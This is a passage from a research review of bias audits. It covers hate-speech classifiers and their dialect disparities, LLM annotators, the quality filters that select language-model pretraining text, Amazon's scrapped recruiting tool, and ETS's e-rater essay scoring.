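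Ten of the eleven differences have p-values below 0.001, but these p-values are not very informative because the test treated the 1,000 resamples as independent observations. Drawing more resamples would have lowered the p-values without adding any tweets. Each set has over a million tweets, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps anyway, and the more important question is what caused them.

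### Holding a keyword constant

One possible cause is that black-aligned tweets more often contain words that annotators tend to mark as abusive. The n-word spelled with a final "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, occurred in about 2.25 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned ones. "Bitch" occurred in 1.7 and 0.5 per cent respectively. In a second experiment, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained one of these words. Each cell in the table gives the rate for black-aligned tweets first.

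| Training data and label | Tweets with the "-a" word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 14.7% / 10.0% | 96.3% / 94.4% |
| Waseem, sexism | 4.0% / 2.6% | 34.9% / 29.0% |
| Davidson (2017), hate speech | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Davidson (2017), offensive | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Golbeck, harassment | 8.5% / 7.8% | 9.9% / 9.1% |
| Founta, hateful | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
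| Founta, abusive | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |

Most of the gaps shrink, and some reverse. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data labeled white-aligned tweets with the "-a" word as hate speech more often than black-aligned ones. That difference would be appropriate if white users are more likely to mean the word as an insult.

The experiment could not have found much effect of dialect on whether the Davidson and Founta classifiers flagged a tweet at all, because they labelled over 99 per cent of the tweets either hateful or offensive (or abusive) for both words and both groups. The keyword alone was enough to get a tweet flagged, so dialect could only affect which of the two labels it received. The Waseem classifier is more informative because the word "bitch" alone did not determine whether it flagged a tweet, and it still labelled black-aligned tweets sexist 1.2 times as often.

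The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the two keywords contributed to the original gap. With the 2017 data, the classifier gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 8.4 per cent of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. Tweets with either keyword account for at most 3.9 points of the first figure and about 0.6 of the second. Without those tweets, the classifier would still flag about 19 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 8 per cent of white-aligned ones. So about three quarters of the gap comes from tweets that contain neither keyword, though many of those may contain other swear words.

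### Collection, annotators and features

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the way researchers had collected the tweets was partly responsible. A few of the Hatebase terms used in the 2017 search were much more common on Twitter than the rest and were everyday words in African-American English. The search therefore returned many tweets in the dialect, but only those containing a listed word, so it left out harmless tweets without one.

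This can lead a classifier to treat a harmless spelling as evidence of offence. Suppose that annotators label 95 per cent of the dialect tweets in a sample offensive, and 70 per cent of the others. A spelling that occurs only in the dialect and has nothing to do with offence is then associated with an increase in the log-odds of an offensive label from 0.85 to 2.94. Training will spread this increase over the weights of hundreds of such spellings and phrases, and the classifier will apply those weights to ordinary tweets that no search term selected.

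Labels also depend on what annotators know about a tweet's author. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets and asked whether each could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes for 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African-American English. This fell to 33.1 per cent when the task stated the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when it encouraged workers to think about the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment does not show which set of labels is correct.

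Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' own beliefs. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 study by Sap and others found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-black language that way.

Sap and colleagues also found that, in the Davidson data, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the offensive label but −0.06 with the hate-speech label. A check of the training labels alone would therefore have suggested that the hate-speech label was applied slightly less often to tweets in the dialect. On outside tweets, however, the 2019 classifier applied that label to black-aligned tweets 2.6 times as often as to white-aligned ones. The likely reason is that nearly every tweet in the training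 sample contained a listed term, whereas most tweets on Twitter do not. Outside the sample, black-aligned and white-aligned tweets differed in their use of words that had hardly distinguished hateful from offensive tweets within it.

The features made the problem worse because word n-grams carry no information about who is speaking to whom. But they can represent a dialect quite well. "Iont" is a one-word feature, and "he be" is a two-word feature. Davidson and colleagues did not examine the weights, so it is unknown how much of the gap came from spelling and grammar and how much from swearing.

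### One cursing topic in the Founta data

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) offer some evidence on that point in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*. They sorted the vocabulary of 75,023 tweets from the Founta dataset into 30 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. They then estimated how much of each topic a tweet contained, given its label and its probability of being in African-American English.

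Most topics had almost no connection with African-American English. Two topics were particularly common in abusive tweets. One consisted of curse words such as "ass" and "bitch" along with the "-a" word, and it was strongly associated with the dialect. An abusive tweet with an 80 per cent probability of being in the dialect was expected to draw more than half its words from this topic. Many of the tweets highest in this topic did not seem intended to abuse anyone. The other topic combined different curse words with personal attacks and pornography, and it became less common as the probability of the dialect rose.

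This suggests that the dialect is linked to the abuse label mainly through one cluster of casual swear words. That would make the attribute less diffuse than the house style in the ISOT news corpus. But the method could not have detected a grammatical effect, because the researchers first removed very common words, which normally include "be". They also removed every term that occurred in fewer than five tweets. This eliminated 57,392 of 65,961 terms, probably including many dialect spellings.

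### Is the data or the classifier to blame?

Davidson and colleagues tested only logistic regression because they expected any bias to come from the training data, not the type of classifier. Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on the Davidson and Founta data and found bias in the same direction. They report that in preliminary tests their choice of classifier did not change the findings. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes work by Zhou and others in which correcting labels to account for dialect led to fewer false positives on black-aligned tweets.

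The classifier still affects the size of the disparity. In a study of influenza tweets (abstract in the US National Science Foundation's repository), neural networks generally treated African-American English less fairly than a linear model trained on the same data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model could learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels. Its experiments penalised the model for encoding dialect, which cut false positives on African-American English by 2.2 to 3.2 per cent without changing the labels. This small reduction suggests that most of the problem had other causes, or that the penalty failed to remove most of the dialect information.

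### What a gap between groups can and cannot establish

A difference in rates is evidence of bias only if the groups deserve the label equally often. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that they do, and add that testing this would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profane speech. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, if anything, but they had no correct abuse labels for either set of tweets. The keyword test removes only the difference in how often the groups use two words, and does not establish whether the remaining tweets were abusive.

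The false positive rate gets closer to an answer, because it covers only tweets that annotators judged inoffensive. Sap and colleagues found that their network, trained on the Davidson data, classified 46.3 per cent of such tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African-American English, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. Nearly all the dialect tweets in that dataset are labelled offensive, so a classifier can flag almost all of them and rarely be wrong. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the system favoured the dialect's speakers.

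The second difficulty is that the dialect labels come from a classifier that counts words. Some of the spellings Blodgett and colleagues found most typical of the black category were disguised swear words, such as "bxtch". If the dialect model and the abuse detector respond to the same words, part of the gap an audit finds will come from selecting tweets that contain those words. Holding one keyword constant does not solve this, since both models may respond to many others.

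Dialect is also an imperfect proxy for race, because many African Americans do not write in African-American English and some people who do are not African American. Sap and colleagues therefore repeated their test on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, 374 of them black and 3,184 white. The average probability of the offensive label was 20.0 per cent for black authors and 13.5 per cent for white ones, a ratio of 1.5. Grouping by estimated dialect gave 38.7 and 18.5 per cent, a ratio of 2.1. Stated race does not depend on word choice, so the gap is not just a product of the dialect model. But the smaller ratio for stated race means that an audit by dialect is a poor measure of the average effect on black users.

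The best way to control for unequal rates of abuse between groups is to compare texts that mean the same thing. Sap and colleagues give an example from Google's Perspective, which at the time scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 per cent, although the second is an equivalent, inoffensive phrase in African-American English. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reports more systematic comparisons on tweets, interviews and YouTube reviews. In some of these datasets, models often gave higher toxicity or more negative sentiment scores to African-American speakers than to others who had said something similar.

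### Identity terms are easier to test and repair

When a single word causes the false alarms, an auditor can build such pairs automatically. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If about 10 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then around 60 per cent of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

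To test the network, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", which produced 77,000 phrases with known labels. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, enough to bring the toxic share of comments containing each of the worst-affected terms down to that of the whole dataset. They balanced each range of comment lengths separately because toxic comments tend to be short. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the template phrases and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

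Both steps depend on having a list of words. A dialect can't be swapped into a template like a single word, because changing it means changing a sentence's spelling, grammar and vocabulary together. Adding harmless examples could help in principle, but developers would need tweets in the dialect, and they would have to identify the dialect before they could collect them.

### Audits of newer moderation models

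Many platforms now moderate with large language models instead of word counts, and developers use them in place of human annotators. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, come closest to repeating the 2019 audit. They had GPT-4 and Llama-3 relabel seven hate-speech datasets and trained classifiers on the new labels. These classifiers still assigned tweets in African-American English to the negative categories more often than tweets in Standard American English, and their false positive rate was higher for the African-American English tweets. Stating the dialect in the instructions to the language models widened the gap, although the same information had made human annotators more lenient.

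*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) kept the content constant, which the 2019 audit could not do. Törnberg wrote 20 confrontational messages in standard English and rewrote them with documented grammatical features of African-American English. Of 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 18 labeled the rewritten versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. Different rates of real abuse cannot explain this result. However, 20 constructed pairs are a small sample, and the test covers general-purpose models available by March 2026, not dedicated moderation systems.

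*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four of those dedicated systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that the group had adopted the slur for itself. The systems' agreement with these judgements was low overall and worst for the n-word, where nearly every system did no better than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

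Chance and Chang also tried to correct the systems by adding definitions to their instructions. Adding a statement that reclaimed language was permitted raised the F1 of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, on reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model's estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, so much of the improvement came from flagging fewer posts overall.

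Larger language models may be somewhat less sensitive to a speaker's identity. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that they changed their hate-speech labels less often than smaller models did when researchers added clues to who was speaking. Dialect markers changed the labels more often than explicit statements of identity did.

The disparity therefore persists in newer classifiers, in the same direction as when researchers first measured it. Its current size in commercial moderation is much less certain. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services, notes that little research exists on their biases, and none of the four newer studies above tested a current moderation product on large samples of everyday tweets in both dialects.

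## Audits of the filters that choose training text for language models

Platforms use abuse detectors to decide which messages to take down. Developers of language models use a similar classifier, the quality filter, to decide which web pages a model learns from. A quality filter's errors are harder to notice than an abuse detector's. A person may complain when a platform removes their message, but the users of a language model cannot tell which pages its developers left out.

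### Why developers sort the web with word counts

Web collections contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so even a short processing time per page adds up. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several filters on about 6 billion tokens in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*. A fastText classifier took 3.6 hours, while a method based on a small neural language model took 216 hours on graphics processors, 160 to train the model and 56 to score the text. At that scoring speed, 8 trillion tokens would take about 75,000 hours.

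Labelling pages by hand would be expensive, so developers usually avoid it. Instead, they use a collection of texts they regard as good for the positive examples and random web pages for the negative ones. Nobody checks whether each of those web pages is bad, and many are not.

This arrangement determines what the score means. If the two sets are the same size, the best possible classifier gives a text with features x the probability

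p(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

where R(x) is how often such texts occur in the reference set and W(x) is how often they occur in the web sample. A kind of text scores high if it is more common in the reference set than on the web, whether or not it is any good. Suppose that news reports make up 0.1 per cent of the reference texts and 5 per cent of the web sample. A classifier that recognised only the genre would give every news report a score of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 per cent. If question-and-answer threads made up 40 per cent of the reference texts and 2 per cent of the web sample, every thread would score about 95 per cent.

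### The GPT-3 filter and student newspapers

OpenAI used such a filter to select web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from its published description as a logistic regression on hashed n-grams. The positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a copy of a dataset of web pages popular on Reddit. The negative examples were 240 million words from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI did not identify the books it used, so the replica may differ from the original.

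On held-out documents, the replica reached an F1 of 0.904 and an accuracy of 91.7 per cent, compared with 69 per cent accuracy for labelling every document a random web page. The filter can evidently distinguish the reference sources from the rest of the web, but these scores do not show how it does so.

To compare texts of the same kind by authors in different circumstances, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools, published between 2010 and 2019. The articles contain no information about the students' families, but the researchers could match each school's address with census data.

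They first examined 10,000 opinion pieces with a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Each topic figure below compares an article entirely about that topic with one entirely about food.

| Property of the article | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election | +34.6 |
| About sport | +24.6 |
| About music | +11.3 |
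| About film | +6.2 |
| About Christmas, dress and holidays | −5.6 |
| Contains "I", "we", "you" or similar pronouns | −5.4 |
| Twice as long | +8.8 |

Length probably matters because the training classes also differed in length. In the held-out data, reference documents averaged about 900 words (30 million words in 33,000 documents) and web pages about 420 (30 million words in 72,000 pages), though some very long books may have raised the reference average. By the estimate in the table, a 1,000-word article scores about 18 points higher than a similar 250-word one.

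### Wealth, education and location

Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores of each school's articles and ran a second regression, on 968 schools. The coefficients give the change in the average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the school or its area | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −0.069 | Yes |
| All adults have a degree instead of none | 0.059 | Yes |
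| Median home value doubles | 0.010 | Yes |
| Number of students doubles | 0.006 | Yes |
| Students per teacher double | −0.007 | No |
| Public school | 0.015 | Yes |
| Magnet school | 0.013 | No |
| Charter school | 0.033 | No |

Areas with expensive homes also tend to have more graduates, so a simple comparison of rich and poor areas would mix the two effects. The regression controls for this by estimating how much scores differ with home values among areas with the same share of graduates. Rural schools still scored lower after the researchers controlled for home values, education and the other features.

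Each effect is modest, but they add up. One school might have 2,000 students and be in an entirely urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. Another might have 500 students and be in an entirely rural county where the figures are 20 per cent and $100,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the expected difference between them is 6.9 + 2.4 + 3.0 + 1.2 = 13.5 percentage points. No n-gram in the filter measures house prices or degrees. Gururangan and colleagues describe the result as an unintended consequence of excluding text unlike mainstream news and Wikipedia.

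Together, the features account for only 14 per cent of the variance in the schools' averages. They would probably account for even less of the variance between single articles, because averaging hundreds of articles from each school removes much of the variation among them.

The regression also doesn't show how wealth affects the score, because it has no variables for topic or length. Students at large urban schools may write more about elections or write longer articles, and the filter gives higher scores to both. Their prose may also be closer to a professional newspaper's. The attribute could therefore be mainly a matter of subject or of style.

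The sample also limits the conclusions, because all the schools used the same website template and kept an online archive of at least 100 articles. The poorest schools may have no such site, and the richest may have their own platforms. The regression also excludes areas where the median home is worth $1 million or more, because the census figures stop there. The coefficients therefore describe these schools and don't measure the gap across the United States. Gururangan and colleagues speculate that the same trends would continue in a wider sample. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other kinds of writing, such as social media posts. Finally, a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood, and a student author may be richer or poorer than the neighbours.

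### Truth, exam marks and literary prizes

The filter might score articles from wealthy areas higher because those articles are better by some independent standard. Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three such standards.

The audit first tested whether the filter's scores tracked factual reliability, using 9,900 articles from news sources that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from sources rated unreliable. The two distributions of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

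The second was marks in the TOEFL, an English exam. Across 12,100 essays, the marks had a correlation of 0.12 with the filter's scores, accounting for about 1.4 per cent of the variance in those scores. A regression that also included the exam question accounted for 71 per cent. The filter gave by far its highest scores to essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, which tend to include personal experiences, scored near the bottom.

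Pulitzer Prizes supplied the third standard. Prize-winning non-fiction and novels scored well, but prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that the filter measures general quality. Nobody had checked or marked the school articles, however, so the highest-scoring ones may still have been better than the rest. A developer could also reply that the filter only needed to remove boilerplate, pornography and computer code, not distinguish good essays from poor ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that prizes and exam marks reflect social preferences too.

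### Questions and answers in the DCLM filter

A filter trained on different reference texts selects different text. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project that compares ways of selecting training text, produced a fastText filter that became a standard choice. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the filter's positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants, and from popular answers on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Few of these texts resemble an encyclopedia or a book.

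Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated how much each word contributes to the filter's score, which is possible because fastText is a weighted sum. The table shows some of the words that raise or lower the score most.

| Raises the score | Influence | Lowers the score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | 620 | Posted | −450 |
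| Additionally, | 600 | Post | −443 |
| assistant. | 567 | Comments | −377 |
| Question: | 448 | About | −341 |
| ELI5 | 419 | 2012 | −279 |

"ELI5" is the Reddit forum's own abbreviation, so the filter has learned part of one website's house style. "Answer:" and "Question:" suggest that it also tracks a question-and-answer format. The list omits the word pairs that the filter also uses, and large weights can mislead for the reasons given earlier. But the pages the filter selects fit the same explanation. None of the fifteen largest sources in a random sample of the web pool was a question-and-answer site, while the top six sources of the filter's selection included Physics Forums, Stack Overflow and two other Stack Exchange sites.

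The selected pages were also shorter, averaging about 2,500 characters compared with 3,500 in the random sample. The GPT-3 replica, another filter intended to measure quality, instead gave longer articles higher scores.

This scheme seems to give news low scores. Seo and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of positive and negative examples and read the texts with the highest and lowest scores. Many texts that scored 0 per cent were well written and resembled news articles, such as a report on companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some texts that scored 100 per cent were meaningless strings of symbols.

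Seo and colleagues suggest that news is common in the web sample but almost absent from the reference texts, as in the invented example above. They suggest that the nonsense scores highly because OpenHermes contains a lot of code and mathematics, and a small classifier can detect the symbols but not whether they make sense.

They present both explanations as hypotheses. They give examples rather than rates, so the share of news that the classifier rejects is unclear. They also trained their own classifier instead of testing the released one, and they were proposing a rival method. Shum and colleagues' list of sources does not resolve the uncertainty. *The Guardian* supplied 0.12 per cent of the random sample and is missing from the filter's top fifteen sources, but the smallest share in that list is 0.23 per cent, so the newspaper would be missing even if the filter had left its share unchanged.

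### A filter as a mixture of topics and formats

If a filter selects many question-and-answer pages, a developer might get the same benefit by randomly choosing more pages of that kind. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. A large language model labelled sample pages, and the researchers trained small neural classifiers to imitate its labelling, then used them to label 200 billion tokens.

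They next ran a quality filter and measured the share of the selected text in each of the 576 combinations of topic and format. They call these shares the filter's implicit mixture. Then they built a second training set with the same shares but picked the pages within each combination at random. A model trained on this set benefits from the filter's choice of topics and formats, but not from its choice of individual pages.

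They trained billion-parameter language models on each set and tested them on nine tasks. The comparison included FineWeb-Edu, a neural filter that predicts how a large language model would rate a text's educational value.

| Training text | Average accuracy | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6% | – |
| DCLM filter | 55.1% | 100% |
| DCLM's implicit mixture, random pages | 52.8% | 35% |
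| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 100% |
| FineWeb-Edu's implicit mixture, random pages | 53.8% | 84% |

FineWeb-Edu's benefit thus comes mostly from its choice of topics and formats. For the DCLM filter, about two thirds of the benefit depends on which pages it selects within a topic and format. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, its mixture recovered 56 per cent of the gain. These percentages are imprecise because they are ratios of small differences. If the score of DCLM's mixture had been half a point higher or lower, it would have recovered about 49 or 20 per cent of the benefit instead of about a third.

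Wettig and colleagues suggest that the remainder may reflect properties that their categories do not capture, such as misspellings and factual errors, which are matters of quality in the ordinary sense. It could also reflect finer points of style, such as the explanatory tone of the Reddit answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The DCLM filter kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu did, even though "Comment" and "Posted" are among the words that lower a page's DCLM score most. The comment category includes discussion forums, whose pages may contain enough question-and-answer wording to outweigh those words.

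### Are the preferences acceptable if the model improves?

Developers can defend a filter's preferences by its results. Filtering is meant to produce a better language model with less computation, and the DCLM filter does that. Shum and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens and found that the average score on seven benchmarks was 28.1 with randomly selected text and 31.2 with text from the DCLM filter. With random text, a model needed 300 billion tokens to reach 31.3. A preference for questions and answers may also be useful in itself, since people often use language models to get answers. Some selection is also unavoidable, as Gururangan and colleagues accept, because nobody can collect a uniform sample of everything people write.

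However, whether a model has improved depends on the test. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU from 30.3 to 34.3 per cent but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.5 to 56.0. The DCLM filter raised both scores, but the model trained on the text it chose was worse at predicting held-out text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 14.0, compared with 12.1 for the model without a quality filter. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Gao, which found that aggressive use of the GPT-3 filter made models perform worse.

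A further experiment by Wettig and colleagues weakens the defence. They chose a mixture of topics and formats that small trial models predicted would give good scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, then used the DCLM filter only to pick the best pages within each combination. Average accuracy rose from 55.1 to 56.1 per cent. Much of the increase came from HellaSwag, one of the two tests they had optimised for, but the other seven tasks improved by about 0.7 points on average. The filter's own mixture was therefore not the best available, even for benchmark scores, though a filter with such a mixture can still be better than no filter.

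Benchmarks of this kind also cannot justify a preference for text from wealthy areas, because none of the nine tasks tests how well a model handles writing by different social groups. Gururangan and colleagues note that dialogue systems perform worse with minority dialects of English, but they do not trace this to a filter. They leave the effect of filtering on model behaviour to later research.

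### Sampling by quality within topics

The Allen Institute for AI applied a similar remedy on a large scale in Olmo 3, a family of open language models from November 2025. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first sorted 8 trillion tokens of web text into Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics, using a fastText version of the neural topic classifier to save time. A second fastText classifier then scored each page for quality, and they divided every topic into 20 equal tiers by score, which produced 480 groups of pages.

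For each topic they chose a curve u(q), which gives the number of copies of a page at quality rank q, where q runs from 0 for the worst page to 1 for the best. A topic with N tokens then contributes

N × ∫₀¹ u(q) dq

tokens to the training data. No page appears more than seven times. In one example, the curve discards the bottom 40 per cent of pages and repeats the top 5 per cent seven times. If all the others appeared once, the average number of copies would be 0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.9, and a topic with 100 billion tokens would contribute 90 billion.

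Under this scheme, a page about food is compared only with other pages about food. The 35-point advantage that the GPT-3 replica gave to articles about the election would no longer affect how much text each topic supplies. Ettinger and colleagues set those amounts separately, by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on benchmarks. The resulting mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software.

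Preferences for a format or style can remain, because Olmo 3 sorts pages by topic but not by format. Its quality classifier was also trained on OpenHermes and the Reddit answers, plus two collections of conversations with chatbots. A question-and-answer thread about politics may therefore still outrank a news report about politics. Sampling within topics would remove much of wealth's effect on the school newspapers' scores if that effect came mainly from their choice of subjects, but most of it would remain if it came from style.

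Adding more categories would help only with attributes that somebody has thought of. For example, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) points out that earlier work on topics, formats and quality ignored whether a text tells a story.

A simpler remedy is to filter less. If a filter keeps about 10 per cent of most people's pages but only 5 per cent of a small group's, the group's share of the training data roughly halves. If it instead removes 3 per cent of most people's pages and 6 per cent of the group's, the group's share falls by only about 3 per cent. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a fastText filter that removes about 3 per cent of an English corpus. But much of that project's general text came from existing collections, including DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu, so the effects of the earlier filters remain in the data.

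### How builders of newer filters inspect them

Builders mainly judge a filter by training language models on the text it selects. *Decouple Searching from Training* reports a check of this kind.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) also read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples. They measured how closely the ranking agreed with that of an older filter, then looked at the 20 samples that had risen most in the ranking and the 20 that had fallen most. They trained billion-parameter language models on the selected text only after these checks. Their classifier uses numerical descriptions from a neural network instead of n-grams, but the same inspection would suit either type.

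Reading the pages that a filter scores highest and lowest can reveal an obvious fault, which is how Seo and colleagues found their rejected news articles. It is unlikely to reveal an attribute like wealth, which appeared in the school newspapers only as small differences between averages. An inspector who read 50 pages without knowing who wrote them would have no groups of writers to compare.

Turki and colleagues trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples and applied it to French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. The Nordic classifier may have learned what informative writing has in common across languages, or it may have learned formatting, such as Wikipedia markup or instruction-dataset templates, which can look much the same in any language. Turki and colleagues say they cannot determine which.

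## Records from deployed systems: hiring, essay scoring and welfare fraud

In most of the audits so far, researchers built or rebuilt the classifier themselves. Evidence from working systems is scarcer because the operator usually controls the model, the data and the decision to publish. Usable records exist for an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon, an essay-scoring program on a graduate admissions exam, and two models that Dutch cities built to choose welfare cases for investigation. The Dutch models use administrative records instead of text, but people also chose the features, which can combine in the same way.

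### Amazon's recruiting tool

The account of Amazon's tool comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Dastin published no model file, data or test results, so the details rest on what these sources said and on what Amazon did not dispute.

In 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building a program to read CVs and give each applicant one to five stars. The team grew to about a dozen people and built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. They trained the models to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

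By 2015 the company had realised that the models treated men and women differently when rating candidates for technical jobs. According to the sources, the models lowered the scores of CVs that contained "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. The models gave little weight to common programming skills, which makes sense, since a term found in almost every CV does not help distinguish candidates. One source said that they instead favoured verbs more common in male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

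Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. The sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not sort candidates in other discriminatory ways, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that "women's" has a weight of −1.5 and occurs in 10 per cent of women's CVs and none of men's. It lowers women's scores by 0.15 on average. Suppose also that 300 verbs and phrases have a weight of 0.02 each, and that each occurs in 20 per cent of men's CVs and 15 per cent of women's. Together they put men's average score ahead by 300 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.30. Setting the weight of "women's" to zero helps the women who used the word, but it removes only a third of the total average gap of 0.45. If the team deletes the word and retrains, some of the 300 terms may gain weight.

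The large majority of men among past applicants, to which Dastin attributes the bias, is probably not the whole explanation. If the training labels had favoured men and women at the same rate, training would not have systematically penalised "women's", however few women applied. Past hiring decisions may have favoured men, or the team may have used past CVs as positive examples and compared them with some other collection, as the builders of quality filters do, so that the score measured resemblance to earlier applicants. Dastin does not report what the models learned to predict.

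Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems but said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but did not rely on them alone. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. The story is good evidence that a prototype went wrong, but nobody has established whether any woman lost a job because of it.

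### Essay scores by country and ethnicity

The record for e-rater is much fuller. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for entry to graduate school, developed this essay-scoring program. ETS researchers had the program, the essays and the human scores, and they published comparisons of the program's scores with the human ones. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects summaries of these studies. Each test-taker writes one essay on a general issue and another that evaluates an argument, and human raters score both on a six-point scale.

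The version they describe has eleven features. Four cover errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Three measure average word length, the sophistication of the vocabulary, and the use of prepositions and common word combinations. Two describe the essay's structure through the number of its discourse elements (parts such as its main points) and their average length. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with the question. A regression on human scores sets the weights.

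The number of discourse elements multiplied by their average length is roughly the number of words in the essay. Eight elements of 50 words make 400 words, and ten elements of 60 words make 600. A model that gives both features positive weights therefore rewards length, even though this list has no feature called "essay length".

e-rater agrees well with human raters overall. On issue essays, its scores had a higher correlation with a human rater's than a second human's did, in every gender and ethnic group that ETS compared. In Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, which summarises research they published in 2012, the average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most groups. Mainland China was a notable exception. On issue essays, according to Wendler and Bridgeman, test-takers there averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29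 from human raters.

ETS found the same gap in a larger set of issue essays from 2009 and 2010. In the table, a positive difference means e-rater gave higher scores.

| Test-takers | Human average | e-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
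| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

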